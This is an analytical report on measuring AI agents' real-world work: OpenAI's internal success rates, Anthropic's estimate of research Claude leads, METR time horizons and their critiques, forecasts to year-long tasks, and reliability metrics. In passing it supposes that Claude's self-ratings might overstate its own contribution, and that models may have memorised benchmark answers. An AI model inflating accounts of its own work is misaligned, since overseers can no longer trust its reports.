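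Researchers also keep some work for themselves. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a catalogue from Epoch AI that divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in all six of the catalogue's main categories grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. A success rate for delegated tasks therefore omits much of the work where the hard part is choosing the right question. In interviews for the November report, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

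In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. This need not contradict the announcement, which was about work done with human direction. For an employer who wants to leave the agent unsupervised, the success rate is the more useful figure.

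OpenAI sells coding agents and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it benefits if people believe agents are advancing quickly. The results are more credible because OpenAI was willing to publish a figure as low as 25%. But outsiders can't inspect the sessions, and OpenAI chose the classifier, the groups and the dates.

### Turning success rates into a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, popularised the measure with software tasks. The same calculation is possible with employees' tasks if someone estimates how long each would take a person and records whether the agent succeeded.

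OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough estimate of the 50% and 80% horizons. The midpoints of the groups, on a doubling scale, are about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. In October, agents had 0.85 successes for every failure on the shorter tasks and 0.54 on the longer ones, so doubling the length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.63. The estimate assumes that this ratio holds at every length, which amounts to fitting a logistic curve, a standard way to model success rates. The 50% horizon is then the length at which the odds are 1, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are 4.

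| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Progress therefore looks much smaller to someone who cares about reliability.

The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the measured success rates, however, because 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in either group. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be about 36 minutes, and at 40% it would be about 2 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 1.8 and 2.4 hours in both cases. Success rates for tasks of a few minutes would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon than any curve through these two points.

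### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal horizons of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compares one horizon from OpenAI's November report and one from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with estimates of what METR's tests would show for recent models, and with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI progress accelerates very quickly.

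| Compared with, at 80% success | Times OpenAI's horizon | Times Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark estimate for the best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

In the last row, dividing the benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours by the two ratios gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 13 to 16 minutes from the rough calculation above, so it is a plausible reading of the company's data. In both estimates, though, small changes in the success rates can change an 80% horizon a lot.

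The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead, into METR horizons, not by testing a model on METR's tasks. Such a conversion is necessary because by early 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the strongest models, but it becomes less certain the further it goes beyond the range of those tasks.

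METR's and OpenAI's figures for human time also mean different things. METR's times come from skilled people who know the field but lack the context of the particular task, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains. OpenAI estimates how long a person would need to do a researcher's task. If that person already knows the company's code, the estimate will be shorter than an outsider's time. If an outsider would need five times as long, for example, OpenAI's 12 minutes would be an hour on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 would fall to about 7.

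Success rates also mean different things, because a benchmark task normally has a solution, whereas a researcher can ask for something that turns out to be impossible. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would never exceed 80%, and its 80% horizon would not measure its ability. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Researchers may also interrupt an agent that would have recovered by itself, so the task no longer counts as an unaided success. Other differences raise the internal figures, because staff can avoid giving agents work they expect to go badly.

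The ratios of 33 and 41 therefore mix a real gap in performance with differences in measurement. Nobody has separated the two, so dividing a benchmark forecast by 33 to correct it would be a mistake. The success rates are firmer evidence. In October, agents at a company that builds them failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI reliably does a day's work alone.

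The comparison with *AI 2027* adds another difference, because the scenario's curve was a forecast of benchmark performance. Readers had already questioned it as a forecast of benchmarks. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's tests as 25 minutes, and one commenter noted that the scenario's curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. A gap between the scenario and OpenAI's records could arise because the forecast was too fast, because the tests are easier than real work, or both.

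### METR's trials with software developers

A success rate doesn't show whether using AI saves time, since writing instructions and checking the result take time. METR tested this in 2025 with a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

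The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerned the models of early 2025. The developers' mistaken impression still matters for studies that rely on what workers report. OpenAI's November report includes a survey of 101 people in which the typical respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, and although the answers show that researchers value the agents highly, they don't measure how much work the agents save.

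METR repeated the study with newer models, and the results suggested that AI now made developers materially faster. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for two reasons, both resulting from developers' growing use of AI.

Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. For example, a developer might have ten equally long tasks, with AI halving the time for five and making no difference to the others. If the developer withholds the five that AI speeds up, the trial will show no benefit, although AI would have cut the total time for all ten by a quarter. METR concludes that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data indicated.

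Many developers also run several agents at once. A developer who runs three one-hour tasks side by side finishes them all in an hour, but timing each task separately still records an hour for each. A trial could measure a whole week's output instead, but people's weeks differ so much that it would need many more participants. METR is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of the agents' session records. Such analysis would bring back some of the problems of OpenAI's method, because it lacks the random assignment that makes a trial's two groups comparable.

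### Anthropic's estimate of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's share of all its research and development, including the work that staff don't delegate. It estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, so longer tasks count for more.

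In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This would count as leading, although an engineer still made the final decision. The 26% is therefore closest to a share of working hours, and the share of output that nobody checks could be far lower. The 26% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic estimates how much of the work AI leads, while OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks they receive. If a company's agents succeed at half of their tasks, those tasks may make up a tenth of its work or nearly all of it.

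The estimate is based partly on Claude's ratings. It would be too high if Claude overrated its own contribution or missed what an engineer contributed in a conversation away from the computer. A constant bias would affect the trend less, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be a small rating error. But some of the rise could have come from raters seeing more of what Claude does, if engineers began to put more of their work into conversations with Claude.

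METR examined Anthropic from the inside, using a different measure. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. This supports the view that Claude does a substantial amount of useful work at Anthropic, but it can't confirm the 26% figure. The estimate had no comparison group without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

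Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires progress at twice the earlier pace with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, and its interval extends well above and below two, so the report alone doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

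A company that is selling shares has a reason to say its product can do a quarter of the company's research. It also has reasons for caution, since investors can sue over misleading statements and rapid acceleration may bring closer regulation. We can't work out from these motives how far off the estimate is. Access for outside evaluators such as METR is a better safeguard, but because of the redactions, readers must still take part of the evidence on trust.

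## How fast the length of feasible tasks is growing

OpenAI's records allow only a rough time horizon, because nobody times a person on the tasks that researchers hand to agents. METR calculates its horizons from a fixed set of tasks, and people have been timed on many of them. In November 2026 the best models had a 50% horizon of about a working week, and it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a working year in the summer of 2028. Many forecasts that work will be automated soon extrapolate in this way, so it matters how METR gets its numbers and whether they apply outside software.

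### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours, and a program scores the model's work on all of them. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

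METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and used more than 800 of their attempts. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, a type of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. METR then runs each model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

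Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by e^(−β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. That corresponds to a β of about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.55. OpenAI's October records gave a β of 0.63, so length seems to matter about as much for real tasks inside the company as in METR's tests.

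With that β, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have these chances:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 200 hours | 20% |
| 2,000 hours | 3% |

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for 40 hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks belonged to which group could get much more out of such a model than out of one with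 a 50% chance of success on every task.

### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31 tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

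| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original or revised tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update, with longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023. For the period since 2023, changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

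The suite soon became too easy for the best models. *How to game the METR plot* had already noted that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. By early 2026, even the larger suite gave very wide confidence intervals. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

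*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 with a new suite of tasks. The suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so longer horizons depend more on judgments about how long the work would take.

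### From a working week to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week. The horizon has to double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to grow from a working week to a working year. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 20 months, until July 2028. At the older pace of seven months, it takes about 40 months, until early 2030.

The calculation assumes all of the following:

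- The best models' horizon really is 40 hours today. If it is 20, the date moves back by one doubling, which is 3.6 or 7 months.
- The doubling time stays constant.
- The relationship between human time and difficulty continues beyond the longest tasks in the suite. METR has no results on tasks that take a person a year.
- Success half the time is enough. An 80% horizon of 2,000 hours would take another 2.3 doublings, or roughly 8 to 16 months more.
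- The relevant comparison is with a new hire or freelancer who lacks the context of the project.
- Progress on software tasks that a program can mark carries over to other work.
- A year of work can be one task.

The last assumption is the least realistic for most jobs. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. By this definition, a bookkeeper's year consists mostly of thousands of tasks that take minutes each. The best models could do tasks of that length on METR's suite years ago, but they still couldn't take over the job, and a 2,000-hour horizon would not by itself give them whatever they lacked. The extrapolation applies better to projects in which each step depends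 on the last, such as building large software.

So far, though, people who extended the trend have been too cautious. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would pass a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes 2.1 doublings, which would happen by mid-2027 at the current pace and by early 2028 at the old one.

### Equal multiples are not equally hard

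On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by letting results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems determine the shape of the relationship. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

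The flat stretch could have made some past progress look faster than it was. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the revised suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 23 months later, had one of 60 minutes. Most of that gain lies in the easy range. If this explained the fast trend, growth should have slowed once the models passed 30 minutes, but it seems to have sped up. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 3.7 months compared with every 5.7 months before. The comparison is uncertain because Opus 4.5's confidence interval starts at 170 minutes, which would give a doubling time of six months. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the flat stretch explains the fast trend.

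The straight part of Fithian's line covers only task lengths that METR has tested. The line could flatten again or steepen between 40 and 2,000 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, whereas each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. A constant doubling time therefore doesn't show that the models' underlying ability is growing at a constant or exponential rate.

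### Critics of the tasks and the timings

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart cannot support any meaningful conclusion, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. They have clear instructions, rarely penalize a single mistake and take place in an environment that doesn't change while the agent works. Kwa and colleagues had scored their tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

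That is a good objection to treating the horizon as the length of real work that AI can do, and METR largely accepts it. It is weaker against the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found similar progress on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. METR also reports exponential trends in other fields, though from different starting levels, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In another follow-up, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

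Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Witkin could identify 35 groups of tasks in the main part of the suite. Of these, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers would raise the scores, and would also speed up the trend if newer models remember more of them. It's hard to say how much of the growth memorisation could explain, but it can't explain agents' improvement on the tasks that OpenAI's staff assign, which have no published answers.

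The human completion times are perhaps the weakest part of the method. Witkin estimates that there were about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through METR's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being fastest, so someone with little hope of the speed bonus could earn more by working slowly. These recruits also lacked background knowledge. On some problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

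One reader replied to Witkin that the exact times matter little as long as the line on the chart remains straight. If all human times are five times too long, correcting them divides every horizon by five and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the error may grow with length, because a specialist's knowledge saves more time on a long task than on a short one. Suppose specialists would take a fifth as long as the contractors on tasks at Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, but equally long on tasks at GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes. The increase between the two models would then be 4.2 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be about 203 days instead of 131. Growth would still be exponential, at close to the older pace.

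Other errors have the opposite effect. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If short tasks take less time than recorded, the models have improved more than the chart shows.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertain human times, including failed attempts and lengths that were only estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the working-year calculation by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current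 pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks seem shorter than they are for an ordinary professional and the trend seem slower.

Witkin is right that the chart is weak evidence about whether AI can replace a software engineer, but the claim that it contains no useful signal is too strong. Reasonable changes to the analysis have not changed the doubling time much, and the remaining doubts are mostly about how the tasks were chosen and which people METR timed.

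### Work in which length hardly matters

The method depends on long tasks being harder for AI than short ones. This was true in METR's tests and OpenAI's records, but two studies of other work found little evidence of it.

In the Center for AI Safety's analysis of the Remote Labor Index, projects that took freelancers longer were no harder for AI. On METR's curve, going from a 2-hour project to a 32-hour one, which is four doublings, cuts the odds of success to about a tenth of what they were. The best agent in July passed 38 of the 240 projects, and project lengths vary widely, so a drop that steep should have been visible. With so few successes, though, a smaller drop could have gone unnoticed.

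Length might not matter in design work for several reasons. A freelancer who makes five animations of the same product spends about five times as long as on one, but the fifth may be no more difficult than the first. This resembles METR's thousand one-hour problems more than its long tasks, in which fixing one fault reveals the next. Agents also tended to fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as being unable to produce a convincing 3D shape. Finally, the freelancers reported their own hours, and inaccurate hours make any relationship with length look weaker, although they would have to be very inaccurate to hide a tenfold drop.

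The other study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covers many more occupations. Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT turned text-based tasks from O*NET into more than 3,000 assignments that a language model could attempt. People who do those jobs gave over 17,000 evaluations of the answers. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded about half the time on assignments that would take a person three to four hours. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded about 65% of the time. Success rates were only slightly lower on longer assignments.

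The title refers to two ways AI could spread through work. In a crashing wave, AI's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer, and the drop moves towards longer tasks over time, so AI goes quickly from failing at a given task to doing it well. In a rising tide, the success rate varies little with task length and rises across all lengths, so AI improves gradually at almost everything at once. Mertens, Thompson and colleagues found mostly a rising tide. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* concludes that this pace gives companies and workers time to prepare.

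METR's curve implies much less warning time than the MIT results. On METR's curve, the chance of success on a task rises from 20% to 80% as the horizon grows about 25-fold, which takes 4.6 doublings, or around 17 months at the current pace. In the MIT results, the increase from 50% to 65% took five quarters. At the same rate of growth in the odds, going from 20% to 80% would take about five and a half years.

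A flat curve also makes a time horizon nearly meaningless. Suppose each doubling of task length reduced the odds of success by only 5%. If the success rate on 3.5-hour tasks then rose from 50% to 65%, the 50% horizon would double about 12 times, from 3.5 hours to more than seven working years. The model would have become only moderately better, and the longer horizon would not mean that it could do seven years of work. For jobs where the tide is the better description, forecasting the success rate makes more sense than forecasting the length.

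If recent progress continues, Mertens, Thompson and colleagues expect that by 2029 models will succeed 80 to 95% of the time on most text-based tasks, with work that is just good enough. Near-perfect success, or similar success at higher quality, would take several more years. A simple check is to assume the odds of success keep growing as they did between 2024 and 2025, which gives a success rate on three-to-four-hour assignments of 91% at the start of 2029 and 94% at the end.

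This projection has weaknesses too. It extends five quarters of progress over more than three years, and its latest models were over a year old by December 2026. The assignments cover only text-based work, and some may represent only a small part of the O*NET task behind them. Both approaches still indicate that models are improving quickly, but they differ on how suddenly a worker would notice. That may well vary between a programmer and someone who writes letters to customers.

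### Signs that the pace is changing

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a check on METR's trend because it doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. An old model tested on easy benchmarks can then be compared with a new one tested on hard benchmarks, as long as other models link the two sets. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

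In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its November 11 newsletter, it reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at that rate. A point does not correspond directly to an amount of work, and Lewis's objection about unequal units applies here too. A steady rise of 14 points a year therefore may or may not reflect steady improvement in what AI can do at work.

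Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the earlier results and compared how well each predicted the later ones. Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three measures. The best fit was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and began to appear in 2024. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among older ones.

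Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, so they can't show whether it also accelerated in work that is harder to check.

A newer and more disputed sign comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. METR used a version of the capabilities index for Anthropic's models, including some the company had not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). It also gives an uncertainty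 range of about 1.3 to 3, slightly wider than METR's 95% interval.

The unreleased internal models make it much less plausible that there was only a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this from the public models alone. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted the data quite well. On that reading, progress has still accelerated, but part of the 1.9 figure comes from a jump that might not happen again.

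METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. The estimate also covers only one company's models over about a year, so it is too early to assume a faster pace in forecasts for all of AI.

Dividing METR's 3.6-month doubling time by 1.9 would also be wrong, because it already reflects models from 2026, including any help that AI gave in building them, and because points on a capabilities index don't convert neatly into doublings of a time horizon. But the working-year estimate is sensitive to even a small change of pace. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours after about 20 months. If the first took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would get there in about 16 months, or about 26 if each took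 10% longer.

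## Reliability and rare cases

An agent with a 50% horizon of a working week is useful to an employer who can tell good work from bad. If a program checks the results, the agent can retry after a failure, using some extra computing time. Without a check, half of the agent's work on week-long tasks is wrong, and the employer doesn't know which half. METR notes that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, when mistakes matter and results are hard to verify.

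How much shorter a task must be for an agent to reach a higher success rate depends on how the agent's failures are spread over the work.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible answer, borrowed from the study of survival times. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

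S(t) = 2^(−t ÷ T)

Here S is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and T is the 50% horizon. The reasoning is that a long task is a chain of steps, and an agent that fails any step fails the task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. If this is right, agents seldom recover from an early mistake.

If T is the horizon at 50% success, the horizon at any success rate p is T × log₂(1 ÷ p). The best models had reached a T of 40 hours by November 2026, which gives horizons of about 13 hours at 80% success, 35 minutes at 99% and 3.5 minutes at 99.9%, with each additional nine shortening the horizon about tenfold.

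Using the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. That gap is 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at the newer pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, agents would complete week-long tasks 99% of the time from about September 2028, if the trend holds and the failure rate is constant.

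### Why the measured horizons are shorter

The model predicts that an 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as a 50% horizon, whatever the agent. METR's measurements are nearly all well below that, at around a fifth in its original study and as little as a tenth for one later model:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (original tasks) | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
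| GPT-5 (revised tasks) | 214 min | 32 min | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (revised tasks) | 320 min | 42 min | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (revised tasks) | 719 min | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (revised tasks) | 350 min | 90 min | 0.26 |

Ord pointed out in a footnote that differences between tasks could produce this gap even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 430 hours. The agent then succeeds on 50% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 7 hours, or 0.18 times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is 17 minutes, compared with 35 minutes if every task had a half-life of 40 hours. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, while the easy ones keep the overall success rate from falling to 50% sooner.

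Part of the gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the human completion times also lower the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be 0.30, almost what a constant failure rate predicts. The ratios alone are therefore poor evidence about how agents fail.

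Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added one parameter to the model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t ÷ T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k values of around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that the further an agent gets in a task, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

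Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of tasks with constant but different failure rates can give exactly the same curve as tasks in which the rate declines, so the curve alone doesn't establish that the rate declines within tasks. Mixing tasks can even hide a rate that rises within each one. For curves of METR's shape, the constant-rate explanation remains possible whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is true of almost every model in the table.

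Sorting tasks by kind helps only if failures depend mostly on the task. If every task carries the same risk of failure per hour, the only remedies are shorter tasks and more checking.

### The same step in a longer task

Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these curves, that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Each problem was a chain of arithmetic steps, each multiplying the previous result by one number from a list and adding another. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps.

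Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version of the task and 573 of 800 at the long version. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the long version's instructions, which added only 144 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps cut success on the first 48 by 32 percentage points, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

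These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the best agents. But it is a reason to doubt any estimate of success on long tasks that comes from multiplying success rates on short ones. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the rest as a separate task, its error rate fell back to the level of the short version. An employer can apply the same remedy by splitting up a long job, but somebody has to check the result of each part before the next one starts.

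### How uncertain the 99% horizon is

Three curves with the same 50% horizon of 40 hours give very different horizons at the success rates that unsupervised work needs. The middle column uses METR's curve with its typical slope, and the last uses Hamilton's typical k of 0.6.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Hamilton's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |
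| 90% | 6 hours | 3.2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 49 seconds | 3 seconds |

The gap was wider still in Hamilton's own fits, where his curve put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's type of curve predicts. The data were not enough to determine which curve was right. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

More of the same data won't help much in measuring a model's 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and its whole revised suite had 228. A system that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a smaller test could easily miss the failures. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every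 model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Diversity is the harder requirement. A kind of case that turns up once in a thousand jobs has only a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300, so an agent could complete all 300 jobs correctly and still fail that kind of case every time.

### Succeeding on every attempt

Repeating a task shows more directly whether an agent is reliable. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. It falls as k increases, unlike pass@k, the chance of at least one success, which rises.

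Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with tau-bench, a test of customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent has a rulebook and access to a database, and another language model plays the customer. After the conversation, a program compares the database with what it should contain. GPT-4o solved fewer than a quarter of the shop's tasks on all eight attempts. GPT-4o is long out of date, but a shop with thousands of customers still needs to handle the same request the same way each time.

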